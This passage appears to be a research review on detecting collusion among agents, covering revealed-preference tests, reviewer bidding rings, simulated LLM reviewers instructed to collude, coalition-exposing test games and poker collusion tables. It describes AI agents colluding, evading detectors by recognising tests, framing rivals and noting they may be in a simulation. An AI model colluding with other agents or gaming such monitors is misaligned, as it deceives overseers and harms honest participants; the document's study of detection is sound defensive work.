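| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 | 2 | $8 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 | 4 | $8 |

On day 1 the agent could have bought day 2's basket for $8 and spent the remaining $2 on something extra. If it always values having more, it must prefer day 1's basket. But on day 2 it could have bought day 1's basket for $8, so it must also prefer day 2's, and no stable preference fits both choices.

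The general rule is the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, which Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, state in terms of costs. Let pₜ·xₛ be the cost of basket xₛ at the prices of period t. Basket xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ if xₛ was affordable when the agent chose xₜ (pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ), or if a chain of such comparisons leads from one to the other. The axiom requires that

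if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, then pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ

In the example, x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, but at day 2's prices x₁ costs $8 and x₂ costs $10.

Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when some utility function explains them. His theorem also gives a practical way to check. For each period, the observer looks for a number uₜ, the utility of the basket, and a positive number mₜ, the value of an extra dollar, such that for every pair of periods

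uₛ ≤ uₜ + mₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

The example would need u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2m₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2m₂, so each basket would have to be worth less than the other. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, notes that linear programming can solve these inequalities. The observer doesn't have to assume any formula for the agent's utility.

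### Extending the test to a group

Cherchye, de Rock and Vermeulen (2011), in *The revealed preference approach to collective consumption behavior*, extended the test to households. A group's choices are Pareto-optimal if no other way of spending the same money would make one member better off without making another worse off. With two members whose utility rises ever more slowly as they consume more, this amounts to maximising a weighted sum

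μ_A U_A(x_A) + μ_B U_B(x_B)

where x_A and x_B are what each member consumes. The weights μ_A and μ_B represent bargaining power, and their ratio resembles the cooperation weight λ in the ranking model.

In Krishnamurthy's version of the theorem, the weights may change from period to period. A group's purchases are then consistent with Pareto-optimal coordination if and only if the observer can divide them among the members so that each member's share satisfies the axiom.

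The result can therefore depend on what the observer knows about who consumed what. Suppose the same purchases as before were for two agents, A and B.

| What the observer knows | A's hours and files on days 1 and 2 | B's hours and files on days 1 and 2 | Fits coordination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the totals | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| They split everything equally | (2, 1), then (1, 2) | (2, 1), then (1, 2) | No |
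| A took the hours and B took the files | (4, 0), then (2, 0) | (0, 2), then (0, 4) | Yes |

In the last row, hours are cheaper on day 2, and A buys fewer of them only because its spending falls from $8 to $2. Each agent's choices make sense on their own, and a shift in bargaining power from A to B would explain the change in spending.

Two days of totals cannot rule out coordination between two agents. The observer can assign everything bought on day 1 to A and everything bought on day 2 to B, and then neither agent's choices conflict. The same method works whenever there are at least as many agents as observations.

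An observer may also know part of the split, for example that A used at least one of the hours. Cherchye and colleagues call such information assignable quantities. Their test searches for a division consistent with this information, using yes-or-no variables to record which baskets each member prefers. They also allow for shared goods, such as a dataset that both agents use, but the observer then has to work out how much each member would have paid for them.

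The simpler version above assumes that each agent cares only about its own consumption. *It's complicated* (2026), a study of singles and couples, explains why researchers need this assumption. Without it, they couldn't tell whether people had changed their preferences or begun to share things.

### A detector for noisy measurements

Exact tests don't allow for measurement error, but the detector in *Statistical Detection of Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2023) does. In that paper, an aircraft manoeuvres while several radars track it and adjust their signals. The manoeuvres act as prices, the signals as purchases, and a limit on the radars' total power as the group's budget. *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) reverses the roles, so that a radar observes a group of drones. In both papers,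 the observer measures each agent's behaviour separately, with random errors.

The null hypothesis is that the agents' true behaviour is Pareto-optimal, and the alternative is that it is not. For each agent, the detector finds the smallest allowance Φ that makes all the inequalities solvable:

uₛ ≤ uₜ + mₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ + Φ)

The test statistic is the largest Φ among the agents. When A and B split everything equally, each agent's basket costs $5 on the day it is bought, but the other day's basket would have cost only $4. Both agents therefore need an allowance of $1.

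The observer then works out how much of this measurement error could explain. If the agents really are coordinating, Φ can't exceed

Ψ = the largest value of pₜ·(eₜ − eₛ)

across all agents and pairs of periods, where eₜ is the error in measuring an agent's basket in period t. The observer doesn't know the actual errors, so it simulates Ψ many times from an assumed distribution. If Ψ exceeds Φ in at least a share γ of the simulations, the detector accepts that the agents are coordinating. Otherwise it rejects coordination.

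The detector is more likely to accept coordination when the observer assumes larger measurement errors. For A and B, with γ at 5 percent and an assumed typical error of 0.1 in each measured quantity, Ψ exceeds $1 in about 0.3 percent of simulations, so the detector rejects coordination. If the observer assumes a typical error of 0.25 for the same measurements, Ψ exceeds $1 in about 37 percent of simulations, so the detector accepts coordination.

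### Which error the guarantee limits

Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that the detector rejects genuine coordination with probability at most γ. Because coordination is the null hypothesis, this limits how often the detector misses a coalition, so its power is at least 1 − γ. It does not limit how often honest agents are flagged, as the error rate does in an ordinary screen, where the null model describes honest agents. The papers call the error they limit a "false alarm", although in a search for collusion it is a missed detection.

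The guarantee sets no limit on how often the detector flags honest agents as coordinated. A program that always output "coordinated" would never miss a coalition, so it would satisfy the same guarantee.

The 2023 paper also claimed that if, for every agent, Φ is no larger than the errors allow, the agents must be coordinating. The 2025 paper drops this claim and keeps only the reverse, that coordination implies a Φ within that limit. The change matters because errors can hide inconsistencies as easily as they can create them.

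Both papers tested the detector on three simulated agents over ten periods. In one condition the agents maximised a weighted sum of their utilities, and in the other each agent chose at random. The researchers compared the share of simulated errors large enough to explain the data between the two conditions. This share should be high when agents coordinate.

In the 2023 simulation, this share was consistently higher for the coordinating agents. But it fell towards zero as measurement error shrank, which Snow and Krishnamurthy found somewhat counterintuitive. The fall also conflicts with their guarantee, which should hold however small the errors are, so numerical inaccuracy is a likely explanation. In the 2025 simulation, which they ran 300 times, the share stayed at 1 for coordinating agents. For random agents it rose with measurement error, so the detector became more likely to call them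 coordinated.

Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest setting γ close to 1 when errors are small. In their simulations, this would reject more of the random agents without missing coordinating ones. But the detector could then miss nearly all coalitions and still satisfy the guarantee.

### Independent agents also pass

Honest agents don't usually choose at random. Suppose A and B have separate budgets, pay the same prices, and each spends its money as well as it can without considering the other. Each agent's choices satisfy the axiom, so the pair passes the test for coordination. With γ at 5 percent, the detector would call at least 95 percent of such pairs coordinated.

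None of the test's inequalities compares one agent with another. When the observer knows who consumed what, the group test is just Afriat's test applied to each agent in turn, so independent agents can pass it. Economists have long known that independent buyers who face the same prices can reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. The test is therefore correct by its own definition, but that definition doesn't distinguish a coalition from independent buyers in a market.

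Krishnamurthy also describes a test for independent play. It asks whether each agent's choice could be its best response to the others in a potential game, a kind of game in which one function captures every agent's incentive to change its action. The observer looks for a single number Uₜ for each period such that

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + Σᵢ mₜⁱ(pₜ·xₛⁱ − pₜ·xₜⁱ)

where i runs over the agents. Adding up the agents' inequalities from the coordination test gives exactly this condition. Any set of choices that fits coordination therefore also fits independent play, and running both tests can't show that the agents coordinated.

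A stricter test would require the agents' bargaining weights to stay fixed. The group would then behave like a single buyer, and its total purchases would have to satisfy the axiom. When A takes the hours and B takes the files, the totals violate the axiom, so no fixed weights can explain the choices. Snow and Krishnamurthy state their theorem with fixed weights, but these choices would satisfy their inequalities. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) sets up a fixed-weight test for couples.

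Fixed weights would make the test compare the agents with one another, but it would still misclassify some groups. Two independent agents that each spend a constant amount on hours and a constant amount on files would still pass. A coalition whose members took turns to benefit, as bidding rings often do, could fail because its weights keep changing.

### Short records and deliberate mistakes

Even agents that choose badly can pass if the record is short. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* that a single observation always fits coordination, because the observer can suppose that the group gave all the weight to one member. In the two-day example, an agent that picked a basket at random from those costing exactly its budget would satisfy the axiom eight times out of nine. Two such agents with equal, unchanging budgets would both pass 79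 percent of the time.

Adding goods makes the problem worse. Crawford and Tian give an example with two budgets in which about 82 percent of possible choices satisfy the axiom when there are two goods, and about 95 percent when there are three. They prove that, for a fixed number of observations, the share that violates it shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows, provided relative prices keep varying. An agent violates the axiom only if it concentrates its spending on particular goods, and most ways of dividing money among many goods spread it too evenly. An advertising agent that divides its budget among hundreds of search terms could therefore behave almost arbitrarily for weeks and still appear to be optimising.

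More observations help if the prices change in informative ways. Krishnamurthy describes how the observer can adjust the prices it sets so that agents without a stable utility are less likely to pass. Adjusting prices this way would catch more of the random agents in the simulations, but independent agents that optimise would pass at any prices.

One careless choice by a coalition member can make a long record violate the axiom, so economists also measure how nearly a record complies, for example by finding the largest share of observations that fits a stable utility. A coalition could also make mistakes on purpose. Krishnamurthy shows how a radar can give up a little performance by altering its responses slightly so that they barely satisfy Afriat's inequalities, which makes its optimising harder to recognise in noisy data.

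### Lawful teamwork and clumsy collusion

Even proof that a group was optimising jointly wouldn't show that it was a coalition against anyone. *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children* (2025) assumes that ordinary couples make Pareto-optimal decisions, without assuming how they reach them. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest applying their detector to systems that operators design to coordinate: mobile-phone base stations that share radio spectrum, vehicles that travel in convoy, and generators that balance supply and demand on a power grid.

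Pareto-optimality concerns only the members' own utilities, so the test doesn't measure effects on anyone else. Generators could pass it by following a grid operator's plan or by holding back capacity together to raise the price. An observer would need to know whether the agents were supposed to act separately and whether customers paid more than the competitive benchmark to tell these cases apart.

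Collusion that harms customers may not be Pareto-optimal for the colluders. The GPT-4.1 sellers in the metal market earned less when they could exchange messages. They could probably all have done better with another plan, so even a perfect test for Pareto-optimality would not have flagged them.

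## Can colluders be found when reviewers bid on each other's papers?

Computer science conferences ask reviewers to bid on submitted papers by saying which ones they would like to review. Many reviewers have also submitted papers, so the organisers can trace each bid to the authors who might benefit from it. Members of a collusion ring bid on one another's papers, hoping to be assigned them so they can write favourable reviews.

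Conferences are a useful test for detection methods. The organisers hold every bid, and the collusion rings are small. But honest reviewers who work on the same subject also have good reason to bid on each other's papers.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) matched 22,495 papers to a pool of 24,854 reviewers for its 2026 conference, far too many to check by hand. In a letter about its next conference, AAAI (2026) described evidence that people might be coordinating their bids to review each other's work, but noted that such mutual assignments can also occur naturally. Its first step was to restrict these assignments, which limits the damage without identifying colluders.

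### How a bid affects who reviews a paper

A program assigns the papers. In the version that Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, studied, software first compares each paper's text with each reviewer's past work. This gives a similarity T between 0 and 1. The program then scores every pairing of a reviewer and a paper:

score = ½ × T × 2^b

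where b is 1 if the reviewer bid on the paper and 0 otherwise, so a bid doubles the score. Suppose an expert with a similarity of 0.8 doesn't bid on a paper, and a colluder with a similarity of 0.5 does. The expert scores 0.4 and the colluder 0.5, so the colluder moves ahead. The program chooses the assignment with the highest total score, subject to three reviewers per paper, at most six papers per reviewer, and no conflicts of interest.

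### Planting rings in honest data

No public record of conference bids identifies the colluders, so Jecmen and colleagues planted collusion rings in two datasets whose original bids they assumed were honest. One dataset contains real bids from AAMAS 2021, a conference on autonomous agents, with 526 papers and 596 reviewers. The other, S2ORC, has 2,446 papers and 2,483 reviewers. Its authors are real, but its bids are artificial and designed to resemble those at a large machine-learning conference.

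The researchers described each ring by its size and density. One reviewer links to another by bidding on at least one of their papers. Ten reviewers can have 90 links, because each can bid on the work of nine others, so a ring with 72 links has a density of 80 percent. For each size and density, the researchers picked authors at random, added links until the group reached that density, and ran the detectors. They repeated this 50 times.

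They also counted the honest groups that were already this dense, and found many groups of ten with a density of at least 80 percent in the AAMAS data and many groups of twelve with at least 90 percent in the S2ORC data. A detector that relies on size and density could not pick out a ring among these groups without also accusing honest reviewers.

### Why detectors miss tighter rings

The detectors missed some planted rings that were denser than any honest group of the same size. The organisers don't know how large a ring is, so a detector has to compare groups of different sizes. A large, loosely connected group of honest reviewers can then look more suspicious than a small, tight ring.

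The simplest detector looks for the group with the most links per member. Ten colluders who all bid on each other's papers have nine links each. If 200 honest reviewers each bid on papers by 15 others in their group, the detector picks them instead, even though each has links to fewer than 8 percent of the others. In the experiments, this detector consistently returned far too many reviewers.

Another detector scores a group by counting its links and subtracting a third of the number possible. The ten colluders have all 90 possible links, so they score 90 − 30 = 60. But a group of 30 honest reviewers with 45 percent of its 870 possible links, or about 392, scores about 102.

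TellTail, a method that had detected fake followers on Twitter, compares the number of mutual links in a group with the number expected if everyone's links were rearranged at random. It was the best of the methods tested on links in the AAMAS data, and it consistently detected moderate-to-large rings that were dense enough. But every method failed on rings of 8 to 12 members with all possible links, even though no honest group of that size was fully linked.

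The researchers also tried Fraudar, a method for detecting fake product reviews. It looks for people who concentrate on the same items and gives less weight to items that are popular with everyone. On the AAMAS data, it worked very well for rings of at least 20 members who bid on at least 80 percent of each other's papers. It failed entirely on a ring of 14 members who bid on all of each other's papers.

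Jecmen and colleagues measured accuracy by overlap, the number of reviewers in both the colluding ring and the flagged group divided by the number in either. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best detector across both datasets averaged an overlap of only 31 percent. A detector that flagged five of the ten colluders and five honest reviewers would do slightly better, at 5/15, or 33 percent.

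### What undetected rings gained

The rings that escaped detection still obtained many of the assignments they wanted. In the AAMAS data, 16 colluders who bid on 80 percent of each other's papers got a fellow member assigned to 30 percent of those papers, and 54 percent of the colluders benefited. Random assignment would have given only about 7 percent of the papers a fellow member among their three reviewers. In the S2ORC data, undetected rings got a fellow member assigned to 24 percent of their papers.

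These results depend partly on artificial authorship data, because the AAMAS records don't name the authors. The researchers chose three people at random from those with a conflict of interest on each paper and treated them as its authors. Reviewers could also withhold their bids from the dataset, and honest reviewers with unusual bids may have done so. Real conferences may therefore contain more honest groups that look suspicious than these data suggest.

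The detectors used only bids and authorship. Jecmen and colleagues suggest that a better method might also use the strength of each bid, the similarity between a paper and a reviewer's past work, and earlier collaborations. This information could help an organiser judge whether a reviewer had an honest reason to bid.

### Honest reviewers already bid on each other's papers

Real colluders are probably more likely than randomly chosen authors to share a research area, because a reviewer who bids on papers far outside their expertise looks suspicious and is less likely to be assigned them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built the rings in *CABAL* from reviewers with overlapping expertise.

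CABAL simulates a conference with AI agents as reviewers. All 140 agents run on the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but each has the publication record of a different real researcher. The agents bid on 100 invented papers, and 92 of the agents are also authors. CABAL runs honest and collusive versions of the conference with the same papers, reviewers and assignment rules. In the collusive versions, about 18 or 47 of the authors belong to rings of two or three and are instructed to place the strongest possible bid on selected papers by their partners.

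Honest agents placed the strongest bid on only 16 to 18 percent of those papers. When agents colluded, the share of wanted assignments they received rose from about a fifth to more than 60 percent. The assignment formula explains part of this success. In CABAL, the strongest bid adds so much to a reviewer's score that it outweighs any difference in expertise, whereas in Jecmen and colleagues' formula a bid only doubles the score.

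When a colluder did review a partner's paper, it scored the paper about two points higher on a ten-point scale than the honest reviewers did, which raised the paper's average by nearly a point. The effect on the whole conference was much smaller, and the 30 papers with the highest average scores matched an independent assessment about as well as before.

Zhou and colleagues then ran several detectors on one honest version and two collusive ones. One detector looks for pairs of reviewers who bid on each other's papers but show little interest in others. It ranks all reviewers on a scale where 0 is the most suspicious and a random reviewer averages about 0.5. The 18 colluders averaged 0.287, and the same 18 reviewers averaged 0.292 in the honest version, where none of them colluded.

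This detector ranked the colluders as more suspicious than average, but it would have ranked them almost as high if they had been innocent, because they had similar interests and already bid on each other's papers. An organiser who saw only the collusive version might therefore wrongly conclude that the detector worked.

This is an example of an honest-dependence floor, the level of similarity that honest agents show. A screen must be set above that level to avoid accusing them. The detectors that search for groups had the same difficulty, as the results with 18 colluders show.

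| Detector | Colluders flagged | Everyone flagged | Same 18 agents flagged when honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links per member | 16 | 89 | 17 |
| Fraudar | 15 | 97 | 13 |
| TellTail | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| TellTail, strongest bids only | 3.2 | 4.2 | 2 |

The detector based on links per member caught 16 of the 18 colluders, but only by flagging 89 of the 140 reviewers. Picking 89 reviewers at random would catch about 11 colluders. In the honest version, the detector flagged even more of those same 18 agents.

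The last row, an average over repeated searches, is more encouraging. When TellTail used only the strongest bids, about three-quarters of the reviewers it flagged were colluders, but it missed most of the colluders. In the version with 47 colluders, it flagged about seven reviewers, of whom six were colluding. However, Zhou and colleagues chose this filter knowing how their colluders bid, which a real organiser would not know.

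Some mutual bidding in the honest version was inevitable because the researchers chose ring members who were well suited to review each other's work. The group detectors were also at a disadvantage because each returns a single group, while the 18 colluders belonged to eight separate rings. Only one conference was simulated, so it is hard to say how large the honest-dependence floor would be at a real one. But CABAL shows why an organiser can't treat mutual bids as proof of collusion.

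Detectors can do poorly against colluding strangers as well as rings of close colleagues. In *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, Xing and Brian (2026) simulated collusion between strangers. No detector they tested against their most evasive colluders scored above 0.322, where 1 means catching every colluder and flagging nobody else.

### Removing a group to see what changes

Zhou and colleagues suggest that organisers also look at what happens after bidding, including whether suspected partners give each other unusually high scores. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, use review scores instead of bids. They remove all reviews written by a suspected group and measure how the results change.

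The idea comes from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a type of auction in which each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. In the advertising auction, the slot is worth 90 to A, 75 to B and 48 to C. A would win, but without A the slot would have gone to B, so A would pay the 75 that B lost.

For a group of reviewers, one measure of influence is

100 × (group's papers accepted with its reviews − group's papers accepted without them) / all papers accepted

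Suppose a conference accepts 100 papers, including eight by the group. If it would accept only three of the group's papers without the group's reviews, the influence is 5. Rabinovitz and colleagues also measure how much the scores of other people's papers rise when the group's reviews are removed, which can show that the group was marking down competitors. They also measure how much reviewers disagree about the group's own papers.

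The test compares the suspects' score on each measure with the scores of 200 random groups of the same size. If n of those groups score at least as high as the suspects, the p-value is (1 + n)/201. At a threshold of 1 percent, the test flags the suspects only if at most one random group scores that high.

To test the method, the researchers planted rings in data from ICLR 2021, a machine-learning conference with 2,594 papers, and from a smaller experiment with 136 reviewers. Some rings gave extreme scores, while others shifted their scores only slightly or colluded only some of the time. In the ICLR data, the three measures together reliably detected rings of about 20 or more members, and each measure falsely flagged fewer than 1 percent of honest groups. In the smaller experiment, the three together detected most kinds of ring at about 25 members, nearly a fifth of the reviewers.

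Rings of 20 were probably detected mainly through their harsh reviews of everyone else, rather than through members' praise for each other. In the ICLR simulation, such a ring would write about 77 reviews, only one or two of them of its own members' papers. The measure of harm to competitors never detected rings that only promoted their own papers, and the measure of accepted papers became reliable only at about 50 members. Rings of two or three, like those in CABAL, would be much harder to detect.

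The false-positive rate also depends on comparing suspects with random groups. Honest specialists may share standards that other reviewers don't, so they could give each other's papers higher scores without colluding. The ICLR data could not be used to test for this because the real reviewers were anonymous, and Rabinovitz and colleagues assigned the reviews to people at random. A fairer comparison would use groups from the same research area, as Conley and Decarolis did when they compared suspected construction cartels with similar groups of firms.

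### Searching without a suspect

Organisers often don't suspect a particular group, and they can't test every possible one. Rabinovitz and colleagues therefore sort reviewers into clusters by research interests and institution. For each of the three measures, a program starts with the most suspicious clusters and adds or removes one reviewer at a time to make the group look more suspicious. The researchers then combine the most suspicious group from each measure.

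This search examines many groups, so a high score could easily arise by chance. To account for that, the researchers compare the result with the highest score in a batch of random groups. When they ran the search on the ICLR data without planting a ring, they found nothing statistically significant.

When planted rings both praised members and marked down outsiders, the results depended on how the three groups were combined. Flagging everyone who appeared in any of the groups caught about 80 percent of the colluders. But only about 55 percent of the people flagged were colluding, so a flagged group of 200 would include about 90 honest reviewers. The search still flagged about 150 people when the ring was small, so a ring of 30 could make up at most a fifth of those flagged.

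Flagging only reviewers who appeared in at least two of the groups was more precise. For larger rings, over 90 percent of those flagged were colluders, but only about 20 percent of the ring was caught. The result was statistically significant in every run only once the ring reached about 120 members.

The researchers drew each planted ring from neighbouring clusters of people with similar interests, which suited this search. A ring with members from unrelated fields would be harder to find.

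The method also assumes that most reviewers are honest. Larger rings are easier to detect, but only until they include about half the reviewers. Beyond that point, the random comparison groups consist mostly of colluders, so the ring's behaviour looks normal. The method performed worse when the researchers planted ten separate rings of 150 members each, which together made up most of the ICLR reviewers.

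Rabinovitz and colleagues consider such large rings highly unrealistic at conferences. Assuming that most participants are honest is less safe with AI agents, because one operator can easily create many copies of the same agent.

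## Can a market designer expose a coalition by setting test games?

Watching agents is often not enough to tell collusion from similarity, because honest reviewers with similar interests bid on each other's papers, and copies of one model may bid alike. But a market designer, who sets the rules and payoffs, can create situations in which a coalition would act differently from independent agents, however alike those agents are.

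### A game that separates partners from strangers

In *Learning Coalition Structures with Games*, Xu, Ling and Fang (2023) build their tests from a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

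Each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents both defect and get 1 each. A coalition that shares its winnings cares only about the total, which is 2 if both defect and 6 if both cooperate.

The designer proposes that both agents defect, then watches whether either does something else. If either does, the two are partners. Each game gives one bit of information. Independent agents follow the proposal and so fail this test for collusion, but they pass the tests for joint optimisation that researchers run on purchase data.

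### How many games the designer needs

In a larger market, the designer wants to know the whole coalition structure, meaning which agents belong together and which act alone. Six agents can divide into groups in 203 ways, and ten agents in 115,975.

The number of possible structures sets a minimum on the number of games. Seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁷ = 128 structures, and eight can distinguish 256, so no method can guarantee an answer for six agents in fewer than eight games. If Bₙ is the number of ways to divide n agents into groups, the minimum is

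log₂ Bₙ = n log₂ n − O(n log₂ log₂ n)

where the last term grows more slowly than the first. For 100 agents the minimum is 385 games. Testing every pair separately would take 4,950.

Xu, Ling and Fang get close to the minimum with an algorithm called iterative grouping, which combines several dilemmas into one game by adding up their payoffs. For example, agent 1 can play a separate dilemma against each of the other agents at the same time. Someone will depart from the proposal only if agent 1 has a partner among the others. If someone does, the designer tests half of the group, and keeps halving until one partner remains.

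Suppose agents 1, 2 and 4 form a coalition, 3 and 6 form another, and 5 acts alone.

| Game | Who plays | Does anyone depart? | What the designer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 against 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | Agent 1 has a partner |
| 2 | 1 against 2, 3 | Yes | At least one of 2 and 3 is a partner |
| 3 | 1 against 2 | Yes | 1 and 2 are partners |
| 4 | 1 against 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | They have another partner |
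| 5 | 1 against 3, 4 | Yes | At least one of 3 and 4 is a partner |
| 6 | 1 against 3 | No | 4 is the partner |
| 7 | 1 against 3, 5, 6 | No | The coalition is 1, 2 and 4 |
| 8 | 3 against 5, 6 | Yes | Agent 3 has a partner |
| 9 | 3 against 5 | No | 3 and 6 are partners, and 5 is alone |

This takes nine games, one more than the minimum. The published algorithm would take 16, one more than testing all 15 pairs, because it also repeats checks whose answers the designer could work out. In larger markets, the method takes fewer games than testing every pair. It needs at most n log₂ n + 3n games, or about 964 for 100 agents.

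### Hiding the test in an auction

Few market designers can make their customers play prisoner's dilemmas, so Xu, Ling and Fang adapted the method to second-price auctions with personalised reserves, a format common in online advertising. The seller sets a separate minimum price, called a reserve, for each bidder. The highest bidder wins and pays the greater of its own reserve and the second-highest bid. Honest agents bid what the item is worth to them.

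On the day when the advertising slot is worth 90 to A, 75 to B and 48 to C, the seller tests whether A and B are partners by setting a reserve of 75 for B and 90 for the other two. If everyone is honest, A wins, pays 90 and gains nothing. B has no reason to outbid A, because it would pay 90 for a slot worth 75 to it.

If A and B are partners, A can lower its bid to 75 while B raises its own to 90. B wins, pays 75 and gives the slot to A, so the pair gains 15. The seller can test B and C together by setting a reserve of 75 for both.

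Each auction reveals something only about the partners of the agent who values the slot most, and the seller can't choose who that is. The algorithm therefore runs a separate search for each agent and advances the search for whichever agent values the slot most that day. Even clearing honest bidders takes time, because each must value the slot most at least once. If all bidders are equally likely to do so, this takes 5.5 auctions on average with three bidders and about 7,500 with 1,000.

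In simulations with 1,000 bidders and a random number of coalitions, the algorithm finished within 16,055 auctions in half of the runs and within 19,510 in 99 percent of them. The simulated bidders followed the theory exactly, so the experiments measured how fast the method works, not whether real agents would respond as predicted.

The method also assumes the seller knows what the item is worth to every bidder. If the seller thought the slot was worth 85 to A, an honest bid of 90 would look like a departure. The partners must also be able to pass the item to each other. If the website required B to use any slot it won for its own adverts, A and B would gain nothing by swapping bids, and the test would miss them even if they colluded in other ways.

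### Watching each agent's answer

A designer can usually see which agents departed from the proposal, as well as whether anyone did. *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2025) uses this extra information to test all agents at once. In its basic game, only one agent has a choice, which is to do nothing or to pay 1 to give another agent 2. A self-interested agent does nothing, while one colluding with the recipient pays because the pair gains 1 overall.

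In the first round, every agent may give to each agent with a lower number. Of the six agents above, agents 2, 4 and 6 would each give to someone, so the designer learns that they have lower-numbered partners. The designer then searches for all three agents' partners in parallel and knows the complete coalition structure after three rounds.

The algorithm never needs more than log₂ n + 2 rounds. For 1,000 agents, that means at most 11 rounds, compared with a guarantee of about 13,000 games when each game gives a single bit. However, the algorithm reduces the number of rounds, not the number of decisions. In the first round, agent 1,000 would have to make 999 separate choices.

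The one-way game also rules out an innocent explanation for cooperation. In the ordinary dilemma, an agent facing a near copy of itself might cooperate because it expects the copy to do the same. That expectation can't explain cooperation in the one-way game, because the other agent has no choice to make.

Xu, Feng and Fang have an auction version too, which starts with a neat trick. The seller offers an item worth 1 to everyone, sets no reserves, and proposes that everyone bid zero. Each coalition then has exactly one member raise its bid, because partners gain nothing by bidding against each other. If three of six agents bid, there are three coalitions. Further auctions find out who belongs to which, and the total is at most

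(1 + log₂ n)(1 + c) + 1

where c is the size of the largest coalition. For 1,000 agents in coalitions of up to three, this is about 45 auctions. It isn't comparable with the 16,055 in the earlier simulations, because here the seller chooses what each item is worth to each agent.

### Generous agents, mistakes and agents that know the test

Both algorithms assume that independent agents never help each other. Claude Fable 5.1 would break this assumption if it behaved as it did in Perrault and Wilder's experiments, where it valued credits for nearly every other agent as much as its own. It would give up one credit so that almost any other agent could gain two. Six such agents would look like one coalition, even though none of them favored a particular partner.

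An agent with cooperation weight λ gives in the one-way game if λ is above 0.5, since it loses 1 and values its partner's gain of 2 at 2λ. A coalition whose members have a lower λ would pass the test. The designer could catch it by raising the partner's gain to 20, which lowers the threshold to 0.05. But mildly generous honest agents would then fail too, unless the designer compared what each agent gives to different recipients.

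A single mistake can also send the search to the wrong half of a group. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, all nine games in the table will give correct results about 91 percent of the time. Over thousands of games, some error is almost certain. Playing each game three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 0.03 percent if the mistakes are independent. Repetition does not correct for a lasting habit such as generosity, because the agent will give the same answer every time.

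The algorithms also assume that each agent belongs to exactly one coalition and stays in it. If B works with A in some auctions and with C in others, the designer may group all three into one coalition even if A and C have never cooperated. A firm can also replace or restart its agent during testing, though 11 rounds leave much less time for that than thousands of auctions would.

The most serious difficulty is that a coalition may recognise the test, a problem both papers leave for future work. Members who know the algorithm can follow the designer's proposal and lose only the profit they could have made in the test. In the advertising example, A and B would give up 15 to look honest. Higher stakes would make hiding more expensive, and tests in real auctions would be harder to spot than artificial games.

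A colluder could frame an honest rival by paying 1 to help it in the one-way game. The algorithm treats such a gift as proof that both agents are partners, although the recipient did nothing, so it would place the rival in the colluder's coalition. Running the game in the other direction as well would be a sensible check.

Language models might recognise a test without knowing any algorithm. In Perrault and Wilder's experiments, GLM 5.3 sometimes mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation. Those experiments resemble the one-way game, but Perrault and Wilder did not look for hidden coalitions.

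### Collusion tables

An observer who knows the rules of a game can also look for mutual help in ordinary play, where there is no test to recognise. Mazrooei (2012), in *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, developed a way to do this for poker. It estimates what every player can expect to win before and after each action. If B's expected winnings rise from 10 to 14 when A raises the bet, A's action was worth 4 to B. Adding up these changes gives

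effect of k on j = Σ (j's expected winnings after k's action − j's expected winnings before it)

where the sum covers all of k's actions in the hand. The results go into a collusion table. This example comes from Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, with one misprinted entry corrected to fit the paper's own totals.

| | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Luck of the cards | Total |
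|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect on A** | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| **Effect on B** | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| **Effect on C** | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

A and B's actions helped each other, but they had bad cards and C won the hand, so the winnings alone would not make anyone suspect them. The total impact score adds up the effects of a pair's actions on that pair. A and B score −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12, while the other two pairs score −10 and −14. The marginal impact score compares how each player treats its suspected partner with how it treats everyone else. A and B score 33, and the other pairs again have negative scores.

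To test the method, Mazrooei created 14 poker programs, seven strong and seven weak. Each group included one pair of colluders, who gave their partner's winnings 0.9 times the weight of their own. In earlier trials, colluders gained 59 thousandths of the big blind (the larger of the two opening bets) per hand with a weight of 0.9, but only 4 thousandths with a weight of 0.3.

Every possible trio played a million hands of a shortened version of Texas hold'em. Mazrooei then ranked all 91 pairs by how suspicious they looked.

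| Measure | Rank of strong colluders | Rank of weak colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Money won | 1 | 11 |
| Total impact | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal impact | 2 | 3 |
| Help given to each other only | 9 | 17 |

An investigator who checked the three most suspicious pairs by total impact would have found both colluding pairs and falsely suspected one of the 89 others. This is encouraging, but the cut-off of three relies on hindsight, and each pair had played 12 million hands together. The falsely suspected pair was two programs that always played to help whoever sat on their right, meant to represent unskilled players who help others by accident.

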